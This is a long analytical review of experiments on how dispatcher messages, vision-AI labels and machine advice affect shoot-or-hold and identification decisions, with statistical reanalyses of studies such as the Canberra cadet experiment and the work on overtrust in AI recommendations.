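Real officers often arrive with information from a dispatcher. In November 2014, an officer answered a report of a Black male pointing a gun at people and shot 12-year-old Tamir Rice within seconds of arriving. Rice had been playing with an airsoft pistol. Using a *Guardian* database of police shootings, Johnson and colleagues estimate that in 55% of cases dispatchers had told officers whether the person was armed.

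The criminologist Paul Taylor tested such information directly, as *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020), a University of Colorado Denver press release, explains. More than 300 serving officers, armed with laser guns, listened to a recorded call about a possible trespasser and then faced a man on a large screen. He quickly drew a phone from his pocket. The officers differed only in the update they had heard:

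- After an update that the man "appeared to be holding a gun", 62% shot him.
- With no update, 28% shot him.
- After an update that he "appeared to be talking on a cellphone", 6% shot him.

The wrong update more than doubled the shootings, and the right one reduced them by almost four fifths. Inlander's *Study: Cops with erroneous dispatch information more likely to shoot in error* reports that Taylor assigned the object at random, so other officers saw the man draw a gun. All of those officers fired, whatever update they had heard. In this scene, a false report of a phone did not keep any officer from firing at an armed man, though a gun drawn in plain sight is easy to recognize.

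Taylor attributes the result to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. He told Forensic, in *Incorrect Dispatch Information Linked to Deadly Force*, that being told in advance about a weapon makes officers more likely to interpret behaviour as threatening, "regardless of the source". His experiment used only a dispatcher, so he is inferring, reasonably, that the same effect applies to software.

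Johnson and colleagues studied the same question with many more decisions per person. Before each picture, participants read a message for two seconds. The message always gave the man's race correctly, and half the time it also described him as "armed". The experimenters warned everyone that the information about weapons would usually, but not always, be right. Of the men described as armed, 75% had a gun, as did 25% of the others.

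The table gives the results of the later experiment, which included 118 students and 100 officers. About half the officers saw the messages. The students also played a version with no messages, in which half the men were armed.

| Participants and message | Unarmed men shot | Armed men not shot |
|---|---|---|
| Officers, "armed" | 21.7% | 14.5% |
| Officers, weapon not mentioned | 13.3% | 25.0% |
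| Students, "armed" | 29.2% | 18.9% |
| Students, weapon not mentioned | 18.5% | 32.9% |
| Students, no messages in the game | 20.7% | 24.0% |

A wrong "armed" message raised the officers' rate of shooting unarmed men by 8.4 points compared with a message that mentioned no weapon. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the harm, because participants could learn that a man was probably unarmed if the message left out the word, which gave them a reason to hold fire. The students' game without messages is a fairer baseline, and the wrong message raised their rate of shooting unarmed men by 8.5 points over it. Leaving out the word when the man did have a gun raised their rate of failing to shoot armed men by 8.9 points. This resembles the omission errors of a gunner who takes the absence of an alert as a sign of safety.

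The messages barely improved the students' overall accuracy. Weighting each kind of error by how often it could occur gives an error rate of 21.8% with messages and 22.4% without. The students could have made fewer errors by following the messages more closely. Under the assumptions of signal detection theory, someone with their sensitivity trying only to minimise errors would have shot about 48% of the unarmed men described as armed, whereas the students shot 29%. So their rate of wrongful shootings rose even though they gave the messages too little weight by that standard, which counts both kinds of error as equally bad.

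The drift diffusion model suggests that the messages worked mainly by changing how quickly evidence built up (the drift rate). After a wrong message, evidence of a harmless object built up more slowly, as in the invented case of the lens that looks like a barrel. Johnson and colleagues also expected the word "armed" to move people's starting point towards shooting, but it moved slightly the other way.

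To check that the model could detect a change in starting point, the researchers had 102 other students play under different scoring rules. The starting point shifted towards shooting when the points rewarded it. Students shot 38.7% of unarmed men under those rules, compared with 20.6% when the points rewarded restraint, so the consequences of an error mattered at least as much as the messages had.

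In Taylor's experiment, a wrong update from the dispatcher raised shootings by 34 percentage points, about four times the increase in Johnson's experiments with messages. Taylor's officers saw a rapid movement and had no stated reason to doubt the dispatcher. Johnson's participants knew that the messages could be wrong, received feedback after their decisions, and looked at still photographs. Any of these differences could explain the gap. An experiment by Mitchell and Flin (2007) found no significant effect when officers heard a "threat" briefing instead of a neutral one before a firearms exercise. A specific claim about the object in a man's hand may have more effect than a general warning of danger, but these experiments were not designed to compare the two.

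### How much a label should change the odds

Probability theory gives a way to work out how much weight a warning deserves. Suppose the gunner thinks the odds are 1 to 4 that the person by the road is armed, a probability of 20%. A brief glimpse then favours a gun by 2 to 1, meaning that such a glimpse is twice as common with guns as with harmless objects. The software adds the label "rifle". To combine the evidence, the gunner multiplies:

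odds after = odds before × strength of the glimpse × strength of the label

The glimpse alone brings the odds to ¼ × 2 = ½, a probability of 33%. If the gunner takes the label as 9 to 1 evidence, the odds become ½ × 9 = 4.5, a probability of 82%.

The gunner should give the label that much weight only if it adds information the glimpse did not. If the software works from the same blurred image as the gunner, then among objects this ambiguous it might label 60% of the rifles and 40% of the cameras "rifle". The label then multiplies the odds that the person is armed by only 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5. The odds become ½ × 1.5 = 0.75, a probability of 43%, so the person is more likely to be unarmed than armed. A gunner who believes the probability is 82% has counted the same blurred image twice, once in the glimpse and once in the label.

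A second camera with a sharp view from another angle could justify a figure nearer 9 to 1, as could software that processes details too small for the gunner to see. The weight a dispatcher's message deserves also depends on whether the caller saw the object clearly from close by or guessed from across a park.

A confidence score of 0.90 from a well-calibrated detector means odds of 9 to 1 that the label is right, but those odds partly reflect how common guns were in the images used for calibration. If four in five objects in those images were guns, the odds were already 4 to 1 before detection, and the detector's evidence multiplied them by only 9 ÷ 4, or 2.25. In the gunner's scene, the same evidence would bring the probability that the object is a gun to 53%.

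### Journalists' cameras taken for weapons

Soldiers in war have killed people after mistaking objects for weapons, and three of the dead were camera operators or photographers for the news agency Reuters. On 17 August 2003, a US soldier on a tank shot the cameraman Mazen Dana as he filmed outside Abu Ghraib prison, near Baghdad. The US military's inquiry found that the soldier had mistaken the camera for a rocket-propelled grenade launcher and had acted within the rules of engagement.

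On 12 July 2007, a US Apache helicopter crew in Baghdad killed the photographer Namir Noor-Eldeen, his colleague Saeed Chmagh and several other men. The crew mistook Noor-Eldeen's long lens for a grenade launcher as he leaned round the corner of a building. The US Army's investigation found that some of the men with him were carrying weapons, and it cleared the crew. Even before anyone looked at the object in his hands, his armed companions would have made it more likely that he was armed too.

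Fadel Shana was filming an Israeli tank in Gaza on 16 April 2008 when its crew fired at him. The Israeli military's chief legal officer concluded that the crew could not tell whether the object on his tripod was a missile, a mortar or a camera, but still judged that the decision to fire was sound. A clearer view of the object might have saved Shana, and so might a rule against firing at an object the crew had not identified.

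All three shootings happened before detectors like those described earlier came into use, and in each case the soldiers had to judge the object themselves.

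## A shoot-or-hold experiment with cameras, rifles and wrong labels

In 2024, researchers at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Canberra put trainee officers in almost the same position as the gunner with the mislabelled camera. The trainees watched film of a stranger near their colleagues, often with on-screen labels in the style of vision AI, and decided whether to fire. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Australian Army, reports that the labels made no statistically significant difference to whether the trainees decided correctly. Other experiments, by contrast, have found that wrong machine advice strongly influences people.

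### The gunner's task

Eighty-one cadets from the Australian Defence Force Academy took part, 54 in August 2024 and 27 in September. Most were in their third year. Sixty-eight had played computer shooting games, ten had operated a remote weapon and four had combat experience.

Each cadet played a gunner operating a remotely controlled weapon from a shelter 500 metres from a checkpoint, covering colleagues scouting on foot. The briefing warned that civilians in the area also carried weapons, so carrying a weapon did not by itself make someone an enemy. The cadets could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. The researchers also showed them the Red Card, a pocket card with the Australian Army's conditions for opening fire. To shoot, a cadet moved a crosshair with a mouse and clicked, which ended the clip. Otherwise, the clip ran for about 20 seconds.

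Every cadet saw 12 clips in random order, six from each of two series:

- In the rifle-or-camera clips, a person in military or civilian clothing came out of a cabin and approached a colleague, carrying a rifle or a camera.
- In the gun-or-phone clips, a man or a woman walked past a colleague, carrying a gun or a phone.

Each combination came with a correct label, a wrong label or no label, which made 24 clips in all. The researchers counted shooting as correct if the person had a rifle or gun, and holding fire as correct if the person had a camera or phone.

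The researchers added the labels to the film, imitating Athena AI, an Australian vision AI product. They show correct labels in screenshots but do not give the wording of the wrong ones. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a journal article by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues on the same experiment, gives the example of labels that identify people as armed or unarmed. Neither text specifies whether the wrong label on the camera read "rifle", "armed" or something else.

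The labels had no detectable effect in August. The researchers suspected that the objects were too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the film for the September round.

### What changed the decisions

The cadets decided correctly in 77.6% of the clear clips and 69.4% of the blurred ones. The blur may not explain the whole drop, because the second group was less experienced in some ways. Twelve of its 27 members were in their second year, while none of the first group were, and fewer had taken the university's course in military ethics.

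To separate the influences on each decision, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to each series in each round. This kind of model adds up a score for the features of a clip and converts the total into a probability:

score = baseline + object + clothing + label

probability of a correct decision = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

For the clear rifle-or-camera clips, the baseline score is 0.84, measured as the log-odds of a correct decision. A rifle adds 1.72 and a camera subtracts 1.72. Military clothing adds 0.27, and a wrong label subtracts 0.14. A wrongly labeled clip of a person in military clothing carrying a camera therefore scores 0.84 − 1.72 + 0.27 − 0.14 = −0.75, which is a 32% chance of a correct decision. With a rifle instead of the camera, the score is 2.69 and the chance is 94%.

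The table gives the modelled chance of a correct decision when the label is wrong. In the first two rows, the person wears military clothing.

| Object | Clear film | Blurred film |
|---|---|---|
| Rifle | 93.69% | 87.26% |
| Camera | 32.14% | 19.55% |
| Gun | 91.85% | 95.90% |
| Phone | 86.37% | 73.77% |

According to the model, cadets shot the person with the camera about two-thirds of the time in clear film and four-fifths of the time in blurred film. They made far fewer mistakes about the phone. The paper's text describes the person in the last two rows as a man, but the figures in those rows match the coefficients only for a woman. The coefficients also show that cadets made better decisions about men than about women, although the text states the opposite at one point.

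Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues attribute the camera result to the camera's unusual shape. They chose this camera because soldiers and software are both likely to encounter unfamiliar objects in the field. An ordinary camera might have caused fewer errors. Similarly, in Correll and colleagues' video game, a few confusing pictures caused many more errors than the rest.

The object had a significant effect in all four models except the one for clear gun-or-phone clips. Clothing had a significant effect in the clear rifle-or-camera clips, as did the person's gender in both rounds of the gun-or-phone clips. The labels had no significant effect in any model.

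### Did the cadets hesitate to shoot?

The researchers conclude that cadets tended to hesitate before shooting. They report that with clear film, cadets were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire, but only 68.9% of the time when they should have shot. With blurred film, the figures were 86.0% and 62.8%.

These figures are inconsistent with the model. Cadets could not have held fire on 96.1% of unarmed people and also shot the person with the camera two times in three. The model also implies that they shot nearly everyone who had a rifle.

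The percentages do not conflict if they are shares of the decisions cadets made. On that reading, 68.9% of shots were at armed people, and 96.1% of decisions to hold fire spared unarmed people. The chart's caption supports this reading because it describes the figures as split by "participant decision". The paper does not give the counts, so the ones below are reconstructed.

The 54 cadets in the first round made 54 × 12 = 648 decisions, of which 77.6%, or 503, were correct. About half the clips showed an armed person. If the two percentages described the situations that cadets faced, overall accuracy would therefore be about midway between 96.1% and 68.9%, or 82.5%, which is too high. If they describe the decisions made, the totals work out with 441 shots and 207 decisions to hold fire:

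- Shots: 304 at armed people (68.9%) and 137 at unarmed people
- Decisions to hold fire: 199 on unarmed people (96.1%) and 8 on armed people
- Correct decisions: 304 + 199 = 503
- People in the clips: 304 + 8 = 312 armed and 137 + 199 = 336 unarmed

The last line is close to the even split in the design. The same method works for the 324 decisions in the second round, which gives these error rates:

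| Reconstructed error | Clear film | Blurred film |
|---|---|---|
| Shot an unarmed person | 137 of 336 (41%) | 86 of 166 (52%) |
| Did not shoot an armed person | 8 of 312 (3%) | 13 of 158 (8%) |

The cadets' main error was shooting people they should have spared. They held fire on most people with phones, so they weren't simply quick to shoot at anyone. When the film was clear, they misjudged 38.9% of the rifle-or-camera clips but only about 6% of the gun-or-phone clips.

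Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues write that AI detection systems must account for the cadets' caution. A designer who followed that advice might make weapon alerts more insistent so that hesitant gunners fire in time. If the reconstruction is right, that change would address the rarer error and could make the more common one worse.

### How large an effect the study could have missed

A result that is not statistically significant does not rule out a sizeable effect. In the clear rifle-or-camera clips, the coefficient for a correct label is 0.00 with a standard error of 0.21. The standard error measures how much the estimate would tend to vary if researchers repeated the study with new cadets. It implies a 95% range of roughly −0.41 to 0.41. Across that range, with everything else in the model fixed, the chance of a correct decision about a person in military clothing with a camera could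 be from 26% to 45%. In the blurred clips, the same calculation gives 9% to 25%.

The Canberra study could easily have missed an effect as large as the 8.5 points that Johnson and colleagues found for wrong "armed" messages.

The raw percentages are just as uncertain. In clear film, cadets decided correctly in 78.6% of clips with correct labels, 78.2% of those without labels and 75.9% of those with wrong labels. In blurred film, they decided correctly in 72.2% of clips with wrong labels, 69.4% of those with correct labels and 66.7% of those without labels. The paper presents these as results for the rifle-or-camera clips alone, but they average 77.6% for clear film and 69.4% for blurred film, which are the rates for both series together. Each blurred percentage is based on about 108 decisions, so the difference between wrong and correct labels is only three decisions.

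The paper is also inconsistent about what counts as significant. By the usual standard, a coefficient must be at least 1.96 times its standard error. The researchers mark the effect of clothing in the clear rifle-or-camera clips as significant, although its coefficient is only 1.80 times its standard error. If that counts, they arguably should also mark the effect of having no label in the blurred versions as significant, since the ratio there is 1.77, but they don't.

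In the model, the chance of a correct decision about a rifle in blurred film falls from 87.26% with a wrong label to 69.60% with no label. Perhaps any label, even a wrong one, led cadets to look more closely at the object. The difference could also be due to chance, since the models contain several label coefficients and only 27 cadets saw the blurred film.

Another problem is that the published models estimate one label effect for both objects in a series, with no interaction term to let the effect differ between them. Suppose wrong labels caused cadets to shoot 16 more of every 100 people with cameras but made no difference to how they treated people with rifles. Average accuracy across both objects would fall by only 8 points, and the average would not show that all the harm fell on the people with cameras.

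A separate estimate for the camera would still be rough, because the design provides only about 54 decisions on the camera for each type of label in clear film and about 27 in blurred film.

### Labels that were wrong half the time

The cadets had a good reason to ignore the labels. About a third of the clips had a correct label, a third had a wrong one and a third had none, so about half of the labels they saw were wrong. If the wrong labels swapped the two objects, "rifle" appeared over cameras as often as over rifles. In the odds calculation used earlier for the gunner, such a label multiplies the odds by 50 ÷ 50 = 1, which leaves them unchanged.

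These labels were no better than a coin toss, so a cadet was right to give them no weight. Doing so was neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion. The messages in the experiment by Johnson and colleagues were right more often, so participants there had more reason to use them.

The cadets did not know the exact error rate, but Dobos and colleagues explain that the briefing told them the labels could be inaccurate. The researchers suggest that some cadets may have decided to disregard the labels altogether. Many reported that they stopped trusting the labels once they noticed a mistake, even when later labels were right. If each cadet saw four correct and four wrong labels in random order, 79% would have seen a wrong one by the second label.

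The pace of the clips may also have reduced the labels' influence. Some cadets found the clips too slow and felt no urgency, and the drift diffusion model described earlier predicts that labels have less influence when people feel less time pressure.

The labels also didn't show whether a person was hostile, which the cadets had to judge because their orders required hostile intent and civilians in the area carried weapons. Cadets reported concentrating on cues that would be hard for software to interpret, such as body language and movement. That strategy makes sense, but it could also have contributed to the shootings of people with cameras if the actors handled the camera much as they handled the rifle.

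Dobos and colleagues' more general explanation is that people trust their own senses over an unfamiliar tool because they have relied on their senses all their lives. That may be true, but this experiment can't establish it, because a person with no such preference would also have ignored labels that were wrong half the time.

For future experiments, the team recommends labels that are right 80% of the time, confidence scores on the screen, several moving people, higher stakes and limited time to decide. Those changes would give participants a reason to use the labels and less opportunity to check them.

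### What the cadets reported

After each clip, the researchers asked the cadets how they felt the labels had affected their decision. The table shows their answers for clips with labels. The paper gives the "no effect" figure only for correct labels in clear film. The other three "no effect" figures are the remainder after subtracting the positive and negative answers from the total.

| Film and label | Positive effect | Negative effect | No effect |
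|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, correct | 29.1% | 19.1% | 51.8% |
| Clear, wrong | 19.4% | 34.2% | 46.4% |
| Blurred, correct | 37.7% | 24.5% | 37.8% |
| Blurred, wrong | 22.1% | 45.2% | 32.7% |

About two thirds of the answers for wrong labels in blurred film described some effect, although the model detected none. Both results can be true because the model's outcome is only whether the decision was correct. A cadet might see "rifle" over a camera, feel confused for a moment and still hold fire, which would count as a correct decision despite the confusion or any delay.

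The answers may also reflect whether cadets agreed with a label more than whether it influenced them. A cadet who has already mistaken the camera for a rifle will probably welcome a wrong "rifle" label, even if he would have fired without it. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues interpret many of the answers this way, noting that cadets rated labels positively when the labels confirmed what they already thought.

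The researchers nevertheless conclude that cadets relied on the labels more when the film was blurred. The cadets' answers fit that conclusion, but their decisions to shoot or hold don't clearly support it. If they had followed the labels more in blurred film, wrong labels should have made them less accurate, but they were slightly more accurate with wrong labels than with correct ones. The experiment had so few cadets that it could have missed a real increase in reliance.

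The cadets were also very confident in their decisions, including the wrong ones, and they were more confident when the film was blurred than when it was clear. Many of those who shot the person with the camera must have believed they had done the right thing.

### The 2023 pilot

An earlier pilot by largely the same team had suggested that labels do influence such decisions. *The Ethics of Vision AI on the Battlefield*, a poster about the project by Molloy, Huybers and colleagues (2023), describes the plan. Role players would act out scenes with weapons and protected symbols in front of a camera on a disabled remote weapon. Software would label the picture, and an operator elsewhere would decide whether to press a disabled firing button. According to the poster, the software can sometimes miss a weapon painted in an unusual colour.

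*Gunning for an edge* (McLaughlin, 2023) reports that the team recorded the scenes on the first day, showed them to participants without AI on the second, and used Athena AI on the third. Boshuijzen-van Burken told McLaughlin that the team needed to learn how soldiers deal with a system that identifies a gun when the object "might actually be a camera with a big lens".

The Army paper mentions that the pilot found "some influence" but not how large it was or whether it helped. Any difference between decisions made with and without AI is hard to interpret, because everything without AI happened on one day and everything with AI on the next. If the same people took part on both days, practice could have changed their decisions, and if different people took part, the groups might have differed from the start. The pilot team recommended a more controlled experiment.

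The 2024 experiment solved that problem by mixing clips with and without labels, but it also replaced the real software with artificial labels that were wrong half the time. If Athena AI made fewer mistakes in the pilot, participants there had better reason to follow it. Both results may therefore be correct for the labels each group saw.

### Why a correct label did not save the person with the camera

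Even when the system labels a camera correctly, most cadets would still shoot the person holding it, by either of two methods of calculation. In the model for clear film, replacing the wrong label with a correct one raises the score from −0.75 to −0.61 and the chance that a cadet holds fire from 32% to only 35%. The researchers' own table of probabilities handles the label codes differently, and by that method the chance stays at 32%. In blurred film, the two methods give 16% and 24% with a correct label, compared with 20% with a wrong one.

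These predictions come from a model that assumes the label matters equally for cameras and rifles, so the true figures for the camera could differ. The cadets' answers suggest how a correct label could fail. For blurred film, cadets reported a negative effect in 24.5% of their answers about correct labels, and the researchers think this probably happened when cadets had misjudged the object. A cadet who is sure he sees a rifle would take the label "camera" for a software error, and might then trust the next label less.

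More reliable labels could have more effect. Suppose a cadet thinks there is a 70% chance that the object is a rifle, which is odds of 7 to 3. If the labels are right half the time, the label "camera" should leave him at 70%. If they are right 80% of the time for both objects, that label should divide the odds by four, to 7 to 12, and lower the probability to 37%. But if he starts out 95% sure, the same label should only lower it to 83%, so he would still believe he was looking at a rifle.

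## Experiments on following wrong advice, with and without time limits

The Canberra cadets appear to have trusted what they saw over the labels. In contrast, participants in two American experiments usually changed their answer about whether a building held enemies or civilians when a robot contradicted them, although the robot's replies were random. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes both experiments. Other studies have found much lower rates of following wrong advice, and their results conflict on whether a deadline makes people follow it more.

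### A robot that disagreed at random

Participants played the operator of an armed drone visiting 12 destinations. At each one they saw eight aerial photographs of buildings, each shown for 650 milliseconds and marked with a tick for enemies or a tilde for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. They answered and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and the robot then agreed or disagreed. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

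Before the task, participants saw a slideshow that included pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. It also explained that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so participants could not avoid harm by never firing. The robot said it could make mistakes and left the final decision to the participant. It then disagreed with the participant in half the trials, whether or not the participant was right. Participants did not learn during the session whether any answer was correct.

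The 650-millisecond limit applied only to viewing the photographs. Participants could take as long as they liked to decide, so these experiments test the effect of a brief view and an uncertain memory, not the effect of a deadline.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students | 423 adults online |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
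| Final answers correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Missile decisions that went against the first answer after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

When the robot agreed, participants kept their answer at least about 98% of the time. In the first experiment, some students had a life-sized humanoid robot in the room and others saw it projected on a screen, which made no detectable difference. The second experiment compared the humanoid with a talking machine and one that displayed its verdicts as text. The text version most resembles a label on a gunner's screen, and participants still reversed 65.1% of their answers when it disagreed, compared with 67.9% for the humanoid.

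If first answers were as accurate in the trials with disagreement as they were overall, the percentages also show roughly how many correct answers people abandoned. Out of 100 disagreements in the first experiment, students began with about 72 correct answers, reversed 58 answers and ended with 54 correct. They must therefore have abandoned about 38 correct answers and fixed about 20 wrong ones. They reversed 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones, so they had some sense of when they were right.

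By the same calculation, people in the second experiment reversed 70% of their correct answers and 62% of their wrong ones. This conflicts with the researchers' statistical model, in which they were also less willing to reverse a correct answer. The figures would fit the model only if more than 75% of first answers had been correct in the trials with disagreement, which is hard to reconcile with 65% overall.

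The robot's advice deserved no weight, so following it fits the definition of automation bias. But the participants had little chance of learning that the advice was worthless, because the symbol was no longer visible and nobody told them the results. In the second experiment, they rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, so by their own ratings they had good reason to defer to it.

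One clue to the robot's reliability was how often it disagreed with participants. If a person is right with probability p and a robot with probability q, and their errors are independent, they disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). This equals one half only if p or q is one half, so at least one of them must be guessing. A student who was right 72% of the time would have disagreed with a perfect robot in about three trials out of 12, but this robot disagreed in six. Participants who noticed this may have concluded that they were the ones guessing.

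Their confidence ratings suggest that many were unsure from the start. In the first experiment, students who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had an average initial confidence of 66, compared with 49 for those who reversed. Those who reversed still averaged 48 afterward. They apparently preferred the robot's answer to their own doubtful one without being persuaded that it was right.

Participants were also more willing to reverse an first answer of "enemy" than one of "ally", with odds about 1.6 times as high. Holbrook and colleagues attribute this to reluctance to kill, and suggest that people may resist wrong advice to do harm more than wrong advice to hold back. If so, a false "rifle" label might persuade a gunner less than a false "camera" label. However, nobody in the simulation was in danger, and a gunner who fears for nearby colleagues could find the false "rifle" label more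 persuasive.

### Friend or enemy aircraft in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, in which people had a deadline as well as advice. The respondents were about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by features such as the shape of the wing tips. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and were told after each one whether they were right.

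They then had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. After most answers, an AI algorithm or a human analyst gave its own identification, and respondents could keep or change their answer. The survey described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still being tested. The researchers chose at random whether the adviser's identification was correct.

Respondents switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. For AI advice, the rate varied with people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. The model predicts a switching rate of 20% for people with the lowest combined score, 25% at the peak and 16% for those with the highest score. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. On this account, people with no background in AI distrust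 it, those with a little trust it too much, and those with a lot judge it more accurately.

The switching rate alone can't establish that, because it includes switches towards correct advice, so someone who switched 25% of the time might have been correcting mistakes. A separate analysis supports the account better. Among respondents who had done poorly in practice, the accuracy of their switching decisions rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased.

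Respondents correctly identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, or 53%, when guessing would have given 50%. Many therefore had little basis for judging the advice themselves. Those who got every practice aircraft right switched in 18% of rounds with AI advice, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of deadlines. Switching after AI advice was about 3.5 percentage points more common in the harder rounds, but these rounds always came last and appear to have had both a shorter time limit and better-hidden aircraft. Any of these three differences could have caused the increase.

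### West Point cadets and civilians

A group of 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took the same test in May 2025. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The cadets switched a little over half as often as the civilians by either set of figures in the paper. The text gives switching rates of 0.065 for cadets and 0.116 for civilians, while the tables give 0.14 and 0.23. The paper does not explain why the two sets differ.

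The cadets also responded to how the survey described the adviser. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when it was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. The civilians' rate barely differed between the two descriptions, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Kahn and colleagues see this as evidence that cadets match their trust to a system's reliability. That would be sensible in the field, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A false claim about testing would therefore have misled the cadets more than the civilians.

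The researchers measured automation bias in the easier rounds with AI advice, where the visible features were enough to identify the aircraft. Cadets switched from a correct answer to a wrong one on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%), and civilians did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). These totals appear to include rounds in which the advice was correct. For rounds with wrong advice only, the researchers' model gives rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

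Even those rates include rounds in which a person's first answer was already wrong. If first answers were about as accurate as in practice (77% for cadets and 52% for civilians), cadets abandoned roughly one in nine correct answers when the AI contradicted them, and civilians roughly one in three.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice at nearly the same rate, 44.4% and 45.1%, which they call algorithm aversion. The number of rounds analyzed suggests a different explanation. The 702 civilians had five easier rounds each, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so about 1,560 rounds with AI advice would be expected. The analysis has 1,592, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. Someone who was right and kept their answer after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected correct advice.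 Such rounds could make up much of the 44 to 45%, so the figures are poor evidence of aversion in either group.

### Does training explain the gap?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI made the cadets less prone to automation bias, though they say they cannot prove it. West Point teaches all its cadets about working with AI. The cadets were also more sceptical of AI than the civilians. Slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while civilians agreed by a margin of about 27 percentage points.

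A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft, which gave them more reason to reject wrong advice. Their accuracy during practice was 77%. The civilians' was 52%, which is close to guessing, so they had little to lose by following the advice.

After the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and AI background, the odds that a cadet would follow wrong advice were still about 60% lower than a civilian's. But a score on five practice aircraft is only a rough measure of skill, since someone guessing would get at least four right about 19% of the time. Adjusting for it accounts for only part of any real difference in skill.

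The same model provides no evidence that knowing about AI protected people. Cadets had much higher AI background scores than civilians (0.41 against 0.25), but within each group, people with higher scores did not follow wrong advice any less. If lessons about AI had caused the difference in how much the two groups followed wrong advice, a link within groups would be likely, although the sample may have been too small to detect one.

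The groups also differed in other ways. The civilians came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, before most people had used the current kind of AI chatbot. The cadets all attended one selective academy and had volunteered for a small amount of course credit. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year difference matters little because identifying aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology. That is reasonable for identifying aircraft, but less so for deciding to accept an algorithm's advice.

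The gap between the groups is large enough to take seriously, but skill at the task could explain it at least as well as training in AI. Testing the same cadets on arrival and again near graduation would help separate the two explanations.

### What a deadline adds

To measure the effect of time pressure, researchers have to give people the same task and advice with and without it. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues did this with the 28 pathology experts mentioned earlier. The experts estimated tumour-cell percentages in 20 images without AI and, two weeks later, with predictions from a working detector. For half the images in each round, a 10-second countdown ran on the screen.

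An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold used for one kind of genetic test. Wrong advice overturned correct judgements in 19 of 280 cases without the countdown and 19 of 280 with it, about 7% each. The sample was small, so a real difference of about four percentage points in either direction could easily have gone unnoticed.

Some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI. Experts often give different estimates for the same tissue, and a change from 24% to 26% was enough to cross the threshold. Nobody repeated the task without AI, so the study can't show how many experts would have crossed the threshold anyway.

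The countdown did seem to increase how far the experts moved towards the AI's figure. The researchers measured this as:

reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

An expert who first estimates 20%, sees an AI prediction of 40% and settles on 30% has a reliance of 10 ÷ (10 + 10) = 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it, a statistically significant increase.

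Reliance of that size is not necessarily excessive. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, a longer analysis of the same experiment, note that it is generally rational to give independent, well-meant advice a weight of about 50%, while people typically give advice about 30%. But the AI in this experiment was highly accurate on only about half the images, so equal weight was sometimes too much.

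The evidence that wrong advice led to larger errors under the countdown is weaker. Among the 38 overturned judgements, the average error was 19.4 percentage points without the countdown and 27.8 with it. With only 19 cases in each condition and widely scattered errors, that difference is about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. In the longer analysis, experts with more experience, or more confidence in their unaided estimates, relied less on the AI.

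*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer effect of time pressure. The 316 online participants solved logic puzzles, using a set of rules to choose a medicine for a sick alien. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%, and gave a short reason that participants could check. Some participants saw the recommendation with the puzzle, and others saw it only after giving their own answer.

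The participants under time pressure saw two clocks. One counted down the 20-minute session. The other timed the recommended 60 seconds for each alien and turned red when the time ran out, though participants could still answer after that.

| | No clocks | Clocks |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong or inferior recommendation, advice first | 41% | 59% |
| Followed a wrong or inferior recommendation, own answer first | 36% | 44% |
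| Average time per puzzle, advice first | 76 seconds | 41 seconds |
| Average time per puzzle, own answer first | 79 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accuracy score, advice first | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Accuracy score, no AI | 0.66 | 0.51 |

The increase from 41% to 59% was statistically significant. The increase was smaller for people who answered first, and the researchers call it marginal. "Followed" here means that a participant's final answer matched the AI's, so it includes people who would have made the same mistake alone.

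Time pressure made the AI both more useful and more dangerous. Without AI, time limits lowered accuracy from 0.66 to 0.51. When people saw the AI's advice first, time limits hardly lowered accuracy, because following the AI was usually right. But more of the remaining errors came from the AI, which would matter a great deal if its typical error were labelling a camera as a rifle.

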